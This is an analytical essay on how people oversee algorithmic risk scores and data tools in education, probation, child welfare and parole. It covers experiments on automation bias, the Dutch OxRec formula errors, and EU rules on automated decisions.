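Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether professionals would correct an obvious error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was right or wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

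| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil deserved 8, had been given 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Pupil deserved 2, had been given 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the mark came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. The difference is 0.2 points in the table, and 0.3 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. The adjusted difference is 22 per cent of the error that remained when teachers thought the mark was a colleague's. When the mark was too generous, whether teachers thought it came from an AI or a colleague made no clear difference.

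The table also shows that teachers' marks were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, whoever the mark they saw was supposed to come from. That mark was wrong by 3 points, and the teachers had a list that gave them the answer. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the mark they had seen. The experiment can't show exactly how strongly, because no group marked the exercise without seeing a mark first, but anchoring seems to have mattered more than the AI label did. A school that replaced its software with a second teacher would still have this problem if the second teacher could see the first one's mark.

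The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they do not suggest that teachers who are confident with technology are the best at catching its mistakes. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI mark work and doubted that it was ethical, but as a group they still left more of the harsh marking uncorrected when it was labelled as AI.

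Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. This is plausible, but they asked for teachers' opinions of the grader only after the teachers had given their own marks, so the teachers may have been justifying those marks. The experiment was also a short survey, and the marks affected no real pupil. A tired teacher with 60 scripts and no list of correct answers might catch fewer errors, while one who knew the pupil might catch more.

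### Scores that change what people care about

A score can also influence an official who often disagrees with it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or giving government loans. People who saw a risk assessment predicted risk more accurately, but they also weighed risk differently when they decided. In the release cases they reacted more strongly to higher risk, which increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases they became more cautious and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid.

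The government has several aims in both settings. A court must weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of releasing him, and a loan programme exists to help people who may struggle to repay. Putting a number on one aim seems to make people give it more weight without being told to. Green cites similar results from simulated cases with judges and law students. Counting overrides would not reveal this effect, because a judge who has become more cautious may agree with the score and believe she would have made the same decision without it.

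These participants were not trained officials and were not responsible for a real defendant. The Virginia judges, who were responsible for real defendants, kept their concern for young people despite the scores. Experience and a settled professional view of what sentencing is for may protect people from this effect, though Virginia is only one example.

### Workers who caught the errors

The best evidence that professionals can correct a tool's errors comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect see a score for the risk to the child and decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required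 a supervisor's approval.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that workers in the same county reduced a racial gap in investigations. The difference between the rates for black and white children would have been 20 per cent if the workers had simply followed the algorithm, but it was 9 per cent with the workers' decisions. The workers were clearly exercising judgement. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were better for the children, though, since an investigation can protect a child or harm a family that has done nothing wrong.

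Something similar happened at Georgia State University, where advisers receive alerts about students who may need help. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers there estimated that advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of the students they contacted.

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, 2024) found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In the override formula, h was lower than f for the worst answers, so their corrections would make any reasonably good tool worse. Allegheny's workers could compare the score with the caller's description and the family's records, which is information those monitors may have lacked.

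### Deferring, ignoring and choosing

People are more likely to defer to a system when they can't check its advice. Automation bias can then lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when a parole board keeps a man in prison because of a miscalculated score. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an adviser doesn't call a struggling student the software missed. Omissions are harder to notice, because nothing prompts an adviser working through a list of flagged students to look at the others.

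Institutions can encourage staff to defer to the software without meaning to. If staff must justify every override in writing or find a supervisor, but can accept a score with one click, accepting it saves time. They may also accept it for fear of blame. Green cites reviews finding that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Explanations don't reliably help. In some experiments, people who saw an explanation trusted the software more even when the software was wrong.

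A warning may help a little. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified medical samples with advice from a biased AI. Of those warned about errors, 93 per cent reported noticing some, compared with 81.6 per cent of the rest, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. People who followed the bad advice more often tended to find it more helpful. An agency therefore can't learn much about whether its staff are checking a tool by asking whether they like it.

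Officials tend to ignore a score when they already have the facts behind it, when it covers only one of their aims, or when they face no consequences for ignoring it. This matches what happened in Dane County and, after the first few years, in Kentucky and Virginia. Ignoring a bad score only wastes the public money spent on it, but if the score is good, decisions keep the noise and prejudice that the tool was supposed to reduce.

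Selective use may be the most worrying of the three, because it can look like careful judgement. An official who already wants to detain someone can cite a high score as evidence and dismiss a low one as just a statistic. Albright's results from Kentucky are consistent with this, and the Greek teachers accepted severity more readily from an AI than from a colleague, but not generosity. An official who can't justify departing from a score might also change an answer in the questionnaire that produces it. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who observed a police department and a criminal court, found that tools tended to shift discretion to less accountable parts of the work instead of removing it.

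### The Dutch probation tool

A Dutch probation tool that was officially only advisory was wrong for years. Probation officers in the Netherlands write reports on suspects, convicted people and prisoners for prosecutors, judges and the prison service. A report may recommend conditions such as treatment or an alcohol ban. In 2018 the country's three probation organisations began using OxRec, a tool from Oxford University that predicts reoffending.

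The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* describes how it works. The officer first investigates the person's circumstances, talking to him and to people who know him. She then answers 13 multiple-choice questions about matters such as his age, previous offences, health and education. The software calculates the chance that he will reoffend within one year and within two, and puts him in a category based on the two-year figure:

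| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 0–29% | 30–49% | 50% or more |
| Violent reoffending | 0–9% | 10–29% | 30% or more |

The officer compares the result with her own view and decides what to recommend. In her report, she explains how she took the tool into account, and she includes its result in an appendix for the client, the prosecutor and the judge.

The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the software in 2025 and reported three faults that had been there since 2018 (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, 2026). The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains two of them. The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and vice versa, so it underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for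 everyone else. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. In models of this type, that means multiplying the risk by about 1.67 instead of 1.77, a small but consistent underestimate.

The inspectorate used computer simulations to estimate the combined effect. For general reoffending, correct software would have put people in a different category in about 21 per cent of cases, usually a higher one. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6 per cent. In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate rounded the 21 per cent up to "approximately a quarter" of recommendations and said that officers used the tool about 44,000 times a year. At 21 per cent, about 9,000 of those uses would give the wrong category. The software most often underestimated the risk for drug users and people with serious mental illnesses such as psychosis.

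The inspectorate told the organisations' boards about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Officers kept writing reports, with checks by colleagues in place of the tool. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, and the ministry promised to update parliament in the autumn.

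The probation service replied that OxRec had never been decisive and described it as a "mirror" in which officers checked their own judgement. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, the government also said it knew of no case in which the algorithm had demonstrably led to a heavier punishment.

If the officers did form their own view first and stick to it when they had good reason, many of the 9,000 wrong categories a year may have changed nothing. The inspectorate did not investigate how far the scores affected the advice, so it can't rule this out. Judges in American courts often disregard scores, which makes the service's account more believable.

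But the absence of known cases is weak evidence, because the ministry told parliament that the advice always rests on a human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards. Relying on officers' judgement was supposed to prevent harm, but it also made any harm impossible to trace. Ofqual had a record of whose grades its model had changed, and the Dutch service could have had a similar one if officers had written down their own estimates before seeing the tool's. The government's answer also covers only heavier punishment. Most of the errors made people seem safer than they were, so the more likely harm was that someone missed out on treatment or supervision, or that someone else was the victim of a crime that supervision might have prevented.

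Other facts make it hard to believe that the tool had little influence. Officers had to use it. A ministry briefing note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that probation advice affects decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial. And when the inspectorate considered recommending an immediate stop to the tool's use, the service warned of very damaging consequences for its work, which is hard to explain if the tool only confirms what officers already think.

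### Why officers did not notice

Probation officers dealt with OxRec tens of thousands of times a year for more than seven years, but it was an inspectorate that found two formulas had been swapped. Part of the reason is that officers can't easily spot a wrong percentage from their own cases. Suppose the software gives 50 of an officer's clients a 28 per cent risk of reoffending, which is low, when their true risk is 35 per cent, which is medium. The software's figure implies about 14 reoffenders, but the true risk implies 17 or 18. Chance alone commonly moves such a number by about three, so even an officer who followed up every client for two years couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. Across 44,000 cases, the same error would produce about 3,000 more reoffenders than predicted, which anyone who counted them would notice. The organisation was responsible for checking the percentages,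 but the inspectorate found that it had no consistent policy for doing so.

The fault in OxRec had also been there from the first day, so Dutch officers had never seen the tool work as its designers intended and had nothing to compare it with. In Allegheny County, staff saw some wrong scores among many that the software had calculated properly, so a strange score might stand out.

The service's training made it even harder for officers to overrule the tool. An internal podcast told them that without OxRec their judgement was no better than tossing a coin. The inspectorate says that this exaggerates how reliable the tool is. It also undermines the safeguard, because an officer who believes that she is right half the time, and that the tool does better, will take any disagreement with it as her own mistake. Nobody had asked officers to check whether the tool was accurate. The inspectorate found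 that the service encouraged staff in some situations to adopt the tool's result, and had not explained the tool well enough for them to know when it was less reliable.

The formulas were public and fairly simple, and anyone with access to the software could have worked out a few cases by hand and compared the results. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, partly because it uses income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, and the Tweede Kamer (2020) published a minister's answers on the subject. But that debate was about which facts the tool should use, and it didn't lead anyone to check whether the software was using them correctly.

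The service still states in its Algorithm Register entry, last changed four days after the pause, that there is "always meaningful human intervention" when officers use OxRec, and that research has confirmed they use it as intended. This may well be true, but officers could follow the procedure faithfully, think carefully about every client, and still have no way to discover that the number they saw came from the wrong formula.

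### Can oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Green argues that cases like this are the predictable result of having people oversee government algorithms, a policy that many governments have adopted. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that the documents seldom cite evidence that people can provide this kind of oversight, and he thinks most research suggests they can't.

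Part of his explanation is that checking a tool's predictions is harder than judging cases without one. An agency usually buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. They have to judge the case themselves and also decide whether the output of a system they barely understand is sound.

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules do harm even if officials try their best. A government that would not dare to let a flawed tool decide can introduce it anyway by promising that a person will have the final say. The promise reassures critics without improving the tool. Supporters can praise the tool's objectivity to promote it, then call it a mere second opinion when somebody complains, as Green says Austria's employment service has done with software that informs decisions about helping jobseekers. If something goes wrong, they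 can blame the official who used it.

He finds the same contradiction in the Wisconsin supreme court's ruling on Eric Loomis. The court praised risk scores for improving sentences but allowed them in Loomis's case because they had made no difference. Scores can improve a sentence only by changing it, and if they do change sentences, a court needs to know that they are good enough to do so. The Dutch service's defence has the same weakness. OxRec could make advice more consistent only by changing what some officers recommended, and in those cases it mattered that the formulas were wrong.

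The best reply to Green is that much of his evidence that people override badly comes from experiments in which members of the public tried to predict an outcome. An override counted as good only if it made the prediction more accurate, but officials have other legitimate reasons to depart from a score. When the judges in Virginia were lenient to young people, their sentences fit the forecast less well but may have been more just. Green also mentions the workers in Allegheny County but gives them little weight, although they were professionals dealing with real families and did catch errors.

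The severity of errors also matters, not just their average number. An official who adds several small mistakes may still be worth having if she prevents a terrible one. Most people would want somebody to be able to notice that a prisoner like Calvin Alexander is 70 and nearly blind, even if board members predict slightly worse on average than the score.

This reply gives a good reason to keep people in charge, and Green doesn't dispute that. He rejects leaving decisions to algorithms alone, and accepts that better design and training could improve oversight somewhat. But the reply doesn't justify using a tool that would be unacceptable without supervision. When Louisiana's parole board released Alonzo Allen despite his rating, it could weigh a warden's testimony against the score. The Dutch officers may have been just as conscientious, but they had no comparable way to find a mistake in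 the software.

An agency that relies on its staff to catch a tool's errors should therefore have evidence that they do. It could put wrong scores into closed files and see how many its officers notice, much as exam boards test their markers. If the officers notice few, the tool has to be accurate enough to use without their checks.

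## What do data tools achieve when they inform people?

OxRec gave Dutch probation officers a forecast about each client that the officers could not check. Data can also inform people without producing a number that officials use against someone. Politicians can learn which policies have worked elsewhere, probation officers can learn which clients already qualify for discharge, and families can learn that their child may not get a school place. Such tools may still not help anyone, even if they do no harm.

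### Research findings for mayors

Research improves policy only if politicians want it, believe it and act on it. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested these steps in Brazil, where elected mayors have a lot of control over local policy, including primary schools.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then buy the result of a real trial, paying with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. They gave larger studies more weight, but not as much as the difference in size justified. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found no sign that officials favoured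 evidence that confirmed their existing views.

The second experiment tested whether presenting research to 1,818 mayors at a national convention changed what their towns did. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the towns to ask whether they sent such reminders. Of the towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent did.

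Mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on new ideas, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. The invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 percentage points. Since only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, this implies an effect of about 10 points (4 / 0.38) for those who did, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points.

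Reminder letters are also an easy case because they cost little, offend few people and bring in money. Releasing more prisoners or closing remedial courses would be much harder for a politician, however good the evidence. The mayors also heard the research from an association they trusted. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) warns that local politicians may face too much information, much of it selected by people who want to persuade them. For example, a company that sells risk scores could hold a similar session.

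### Measuring programmes instead of prisoners

A charity that teaches prisoners usually can't find out whether they reoffend, because criminal records are confidential. Since 2013 a small team in the British Ministry of Justice, the Justice Data Lab, has helped such organisations in England and Wales. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of Justice Data Lab statistics* (2025), an organisation sends the team a list of the people it has worked with, and the team finds them in police records. The organisation gets back figures for the whole group, according to the What Works blog's *Using data to help break the cycle of reoffending* (2018).

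These figures mean little without a fair comparison, since people who join a course often differ from those who don't. The team uses a method called propensity score matching:

1. It uses facts such as age, criminal history and drug use to estimate how likely each person was to join the programme. This probability is the propensity score.
2. It gives more weight to non-participants who closely resemble the participants, and less weight to the others.
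3. It compares the participants' reoffending rate with the weighted rate for the non-participants.

The Ministry of Justice's *Open University report (2nd analysis)* (2026) applies the method to prisoners who studied for degrees by distance learning. Of 4,286 male students, 12 per cent committed a proven reoffence within a year of release, compared with 16 per cent of the matched group. The students committed 28 offences per 100 men, and the matched group committed 44.

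The ministry's figures also show how much the matching matters. Before weighting, 43 per cent of the 159,379 men in the comparison group had reoffended. Comparing the students with these men directly would have given a difference of 31 percentage points, about eight times the estimated effect of the course, but most of that difference came from the kind of men who enrolled.

Some of the remaining 4 points may have the same cause. Before starting, students must have lower-level qualifications, pass a suitability check and arrange funding. A man who does all this in prison may be more determined to change than his records show. The ministry did match on attitudes to offending and thinking skills, but it had information about such risks and needs for only 65 per cent of the male students. It also left out nearly 9,900 other male participants because it couldn't link them to a suitable sentence.

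The results for 338 women were less clear. Nine per cent of the students reoffended, compared with 8 per cent of the matched group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the students committed fewer offences. The ministry explains what the university can claim from each result. For the women's reoffending rate, the university can say that the evidence is unclear, but not that the course had no effect.

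The Office for Statistics Regulation calls the team's approach consistent and rigorous. The team has reported larger differences for some programmes. In the Ministry of Justice's *Reoffending behaviour after support from LandWorks* (2026), 13 per cent of men supported by LandWorks, a charity in Devon, reoffended, compared with 21 per cent of the matched group.

If one of these estimates is wrong, a good course may lose its funding, or a useless one may keep it. That can hurt prisoners, but none of them is refused parole because a formula has rated him dangerous. People also have to decide how to act on the results. A prison governor who believes the Open University figures still has to find teachers, study space and money, perhaps by taking them from another programme.

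### Showing staff who already qualifies

Some people stay in prison or under close supervision because nobody has noticed that they qualify for release or lighter supervision. Recidiviz, an American non-profit, makes software that compares people's records with a state's written criteria. Its *Supervision Classification & Discharge* describes how the software shows officers which clients qualify for lighter supervision or early discharge. According to Recidiviz's *Following through on Bipartisan Criminal Justice Reform*, the software can also show who is one requirement short, such as a man who only has to prove that he attended his last Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. In one state, Recidiviz found that nearly 12 per cent of prisoners were already eligible to go home.

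An officer can check this kind of information. Tennessee, for example, has a light, mostly remote form of supervision called compliant reporting. Recidiviz's *How Eligibility Analysis Improves Racial Equity* explains that people must meet 13 criteria to qualify, including a clean drug test in the past year and fines of less than $2,000. If the software leaves someone out because a test result is missing, the officer can look for the result. A wrong risk score would be harder for her to correct. It also matters less if she simply follows the software's list, because she is then applying the state's own rules, as long as the records are right.

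The rules may still be bad. Someone who owes $2,100 doesn't qualify, however well he has behaved, and a requirement about money is likely to exclude poor people. Recidiviz therefore built a second tool that simulates how each requirement affects racial disparities, so that Tennessee's officials can decide which requirements are worth keeping.

Recidiviz reports that in one year its software helped officers discharge 2,000 people who had already met all their supervision requirements. Many of them would have been discharged later anyway, so without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much difference the software made. It saved 500 years of supervision if each person left three months early, but fewer than 40 if officers would otherwise have discharged them within a week.

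Evidence from Illinois is reassuring about the risk of earlier discharge. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* examines a reform that cut supervision from 12 months to 6 for some people on parole. Fewer of them went back to prison, mainly because the state sent fewer people back for breaking parole conditions. Their rate of return for new crimes did not change. The reform applied to a whole class of people, so the result may not carry over exactly to those whom Recidiviz's software identifies, but the people it identifies have already met a state's requirements and are unlikely to be riskier.

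### Early warnings in schools

By the 2014/15 school year, about half of American public high schools had an early-warning system to find pupils who might not graduate. Some list pupils who have crossed a threshold, such as missing a tenth of their lessons, and others calculate a risk score.

One system of the first kind, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), combines such a list with a routine for staff. A team meets to review the data, chooses help for each pupil and then checks whether it is working. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in the Midwest to start using EWIMS or to carry on as before. After a year, they compared 37,671 pupils:

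| Percentage of pupils | EWIMS schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10 per cent of lessons | 10 | 14 |
| Failed a course | 21 | 26 |
| Had low average grades | 17 | 19 |
| Suspended at least once | 9 | 9 |
| Had too few credits to be on track to graduate | 14 | 14 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. They are large for a single year, but their cause is unclear. EWIMS schools did not review data more often than the other schools or offer more kinds of help. According to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, only two schools carried out the full routine at a moderate or high level, and eight gave up during the year. Staff had too little time, and some had trouble getting their data into the software. Perhaps simply having a team responsible for struggling pupils made teachers pay more attention to attendance.

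A similar trial in 41 high schools gave some of them a half-time staff member to run the system. Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention*, again found fewer pupils with very poor attendance in the schools with the extra staff member. But they found no significant effect on the two outcomes they had chosen in advance, the average attendance rate and the credits pupils earned. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more pupils graduated.

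### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, calculated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8, aged about 10 to 14, would graduate from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list with each pupil's name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023).

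Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 of these pupils. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80, better than most of the criminal justice tools. On-time graduation rates were 97 per cent for pupils marked green, 83 per cent for yellow and just under 70 per cent for red.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils on either side of a cutoff. A pupil with a predicted 75 per cent chance of graduating was usually labelled red, while one with a 76 per cent chance was labelled yellow. Such pupils are nearly identical, so a clear difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the colour and whatever schools did about it. The red label seemed to raise the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of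 2 points to a rise of 12, so the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

The system may still have helped pupils, because the method compares red with yellow and would miss any benefit that both groups received. The state had produced accurate predictions for a decade, but Liu and colleagues point out that it never prescribed how schools should respond and did not systematically record what help pupils got. So nobody can tell whether schools ignored the warnings, lacked the staff to act on them or offered help that didn't work.

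### Is it enough to know the school?

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about pupils' schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They used each model to select the 11 per cent of pupils it rated at highest risk, the same share that the state's system marked red. Of the pupils selected by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected by the school-based model.

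The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help, because both groups contain plenty of pupils who need it. Whether they are right depends on how the help works. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11 per cent is about 7,150:

| | Chosen by individual scores | Chosen by school and district |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who do not graduate on time | 2,790 | 2,290 |
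| Extra graduates if help adds 5 points to everyone's chance | 360 | 360 |
| Extra graduates if help rescues one in eight who would fail | 350 | 290 |

The researchers assume that help works as in the second row, where using individual scores produces no additional graduates. If help works as in the third row, using individual scores produces about a fifth more graduates. The school-based group may respond better to help, because its pupils had higher attendance and test scores and so were less far behind, but no experiment has settled this.

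Choosing by school is also cheaper and easy for anyone to understand, and it lets a state pay for things that can't be given to one pupil alone, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news organisation that investigated the system, that choosing by school offers a "much more actionable way" of raising graduation rates. The main drawback of this approach is that it misses struggling pupils at good schools. About 10 per cent of pupils fell outside the school-based group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating. A state could fund the weakest schools and leave teachers at other schools to find these pupils.

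The approach suits Wisconsin because its schools are so unequal. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10 per cent of its dropouts. About 70 per cent of their pupils graduate, compared with about 90 per cent across the state. Raising those five schools to the state average would cut Wisconsin's dropouts by roughly 7 per cent, but nobody has a reliable way to do that. The researchers conclude that it is easy to find pupils at risk, but that there is a shortage of measures that work. They warn against assuming the same is true in a place like New York City.

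Levy and colleagues describe a related political danger, that addressing the part of a problem that software can handle may draw attention away from other reforms and satisfy the demand that "something must be done". A government can buy a dropout predictor much faster than it can improve five schools, and can announce the purchase as action on dropouts.

### Warnings to families

A prediction can also go to the person it is about. In Chile, families apply for schools by ranking them on a national website. The placement procedure gives them no reason to lie about their preferences, but a family that lists too few schools may get no place. Felipe Arteaga and colleagues found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (2022) that parents tend to overestimate their chances and so stop looking for schools too soon.

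The website began simulating the result of each application and warning families at high risk of getting no place. About 22 per cent of families who got a warning added schools to their lists, and those families' risk of getting no place fell by 58 per cent. Their children also ended up at schools that did somewhat more to raise test scores. The researchers tested similar warnings in New Haven, Connecticut.

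The warning is an individual prediction and can be wrong, but it can do little harm, because the family can add a school or ignore the warning and keeps its original choices either way. The supply of schools limits the benefit. A warning can lead a family to a school it hadn't considered that has free places, but it can't create a place at a popular one. Some of the families who changed nothing may have had no acceptable school to add.

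### Public figures and league tables

Citizens can also use data to judge institutions, if governments publish it. American states spend about $80 billion a year on prisons and related services, but the CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* reports that complete figures on how many released prisoners return to prison have long been hard to get. Eleven states have not published figures for recent years.

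Published figures can mislead too. After Illinois shortened parole, fewer people returned to prison, but the number returning for new crimes did not fall. A voter who compared return rates would conclude that Illinois had become better at reforming prisoners, when the drop came mostly from sending fewer people back for breaking parole rules. A state's return rate could also rise because it released riskier prisoners, even if its prisons did excellent work with them. A useful table would separate returns for new crimes from returns for broken rules and take account of who was released, as the Justice Data Lab does for individual programmes.

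Rankings have stronger effects when institutions know that people are watching. Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, while England kept them. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth found that results in Wales then fell behind England's by nearly two GCSE grades per pupil in total across all subjects, although schools at the top of the old tables were unaffected. This suggests that public comparison puts useful pressure on weaker schools.

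The same pressure leads schools to concentrate on whatever the tables measure. For years, English tables highlighted the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above. A teacher with a free hour each week could improve the school's position by helping a pupil move from a D to a C, but not by helping another move from an F to an E or from a B to an A. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found this pattern in Chicago after schools there became accountable for how many pupils passed a test. Scores rose for pupils in the middle, but the weakest pupils gained little or nothing. England later adopted a measure that counts every pupil's progress. This reduces the problem, but the measure still leaves out anything that exams don't test.

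Recidiviz's dashboards also show managers which officers have a backlog of eligible clients or rarely discharge anyone. This may prompt a careless officer to act, but it may also push a careful one to improve her numbers by discharging people too soon. The result depends on whether her manager asks about the cases or looks only at the discharge rate.

### Labels and changes of purpose

A dropout warning may harm the pupil it is meant to help. Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness": Structural (In)justice Lenses on AI for Education*, argue that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, and that it continues an old tendency to stigmatise pupils who drop out. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two black students who had recently finished school in Wisconsin thought the label "high risk" discouraged pupils who were already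 struggling, and objected that the system gave it to white pupils much less often.

The comparison of red and yellow pupils is a partial test of this, because it measures the total effect of the label, including any help and discouragement. A large overall harm looks unlikely, at least for pupils near the cutoff. The result is weaker evidence about pupils with much lower scores, whom teachers may be more likely to give up on. Many pupils didn't know the system existed, so any harm would have come mostly from how adults treated them.

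Whether the labels were unfair to black and Hispanic pupils depends on what schools did with them. Perdomo and colleagues found that among pupils who actually had an 80 per cent chance of graduating, the system gave white pupils scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped white pupils before others with the same risk. If a red label gets a pupil a tutor, the system gave pupils of colour too little priority. If the label only makes teachers expect less, pupils of colour are better off without it, but they still received it more often because more of them were at risk. The state could not have known which error mattered more without recording what schools did.

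A tool can also be put to a new purpose after people have accepted it. Louisiana's TIGER score was meant to identify prisoners who needed counselling, but legislators later used it to bar those prisoners from parole. A school could use red labels to keep pupils out of difficult courses. A probation service could use a list of people who are one requirement short of discharge to punish them for not meeting that requirement.

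A good purpose is weak protection against misuse, because the next government can have a different one. Information is harder to misuse when the person it describes can see and correct it, as a client in Tennessee can if his record shows a fine he has already paid. Figures about a whole programme or school are even harder to use against an individual, because they contain no score for him. Officials could use them to cut a course or close a school, but they would have to do it openly and to everyone there at once.

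## What does the law reserve for a person?

Louisiana's binding parole score would have faced several legal obstacles in the EU. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the AI Act imposes duties on suppliers and users of certain kinds of software. Britain has its own version of the data protection rules, and England's exam regulator requires a human marker. Courts in the United States and Canada have mostly dealt with scores used only as advice.

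### Decisions that software makes alone

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the EU treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

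A university that let software reject applicants would need one of these exceptions. Consent is a doubtful basis, because an applicant may think she will be rejected if she refuses.

Prisons and probation services come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception. A European legislature could therefore make a risk score binding, but it would have to give prisoners the right to have a person look at their case. The directive does not specify how much that person must be able to change. If an official could only check the arithmetic, the right would not help a man like Calvin Alexander, whose score left out what he had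 done in prison.

Most arguments about these rules concern the word "solely". If any human involvement were enough, an agency could avoid the rules by having a clerk press a button. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 therefore require more than a "token gesture". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, when Uber argued that its staff had reviewed decisions to remove drivers suspected of fraud. The judges found the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because the company had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to do.

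An inspector can easily check whether a probation officer is allowed to depart from a score and has the rest of the file. It is much harder to check whether she thought about the case, and an officer who agrees with every score may have considered each case carefully.

### When a score counts as a decision

An agency can also avoid Article 22 by splitting the work. One body calculates a score, another makes the decision, and each can say the rule doesn't apply to it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The company replied that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

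The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

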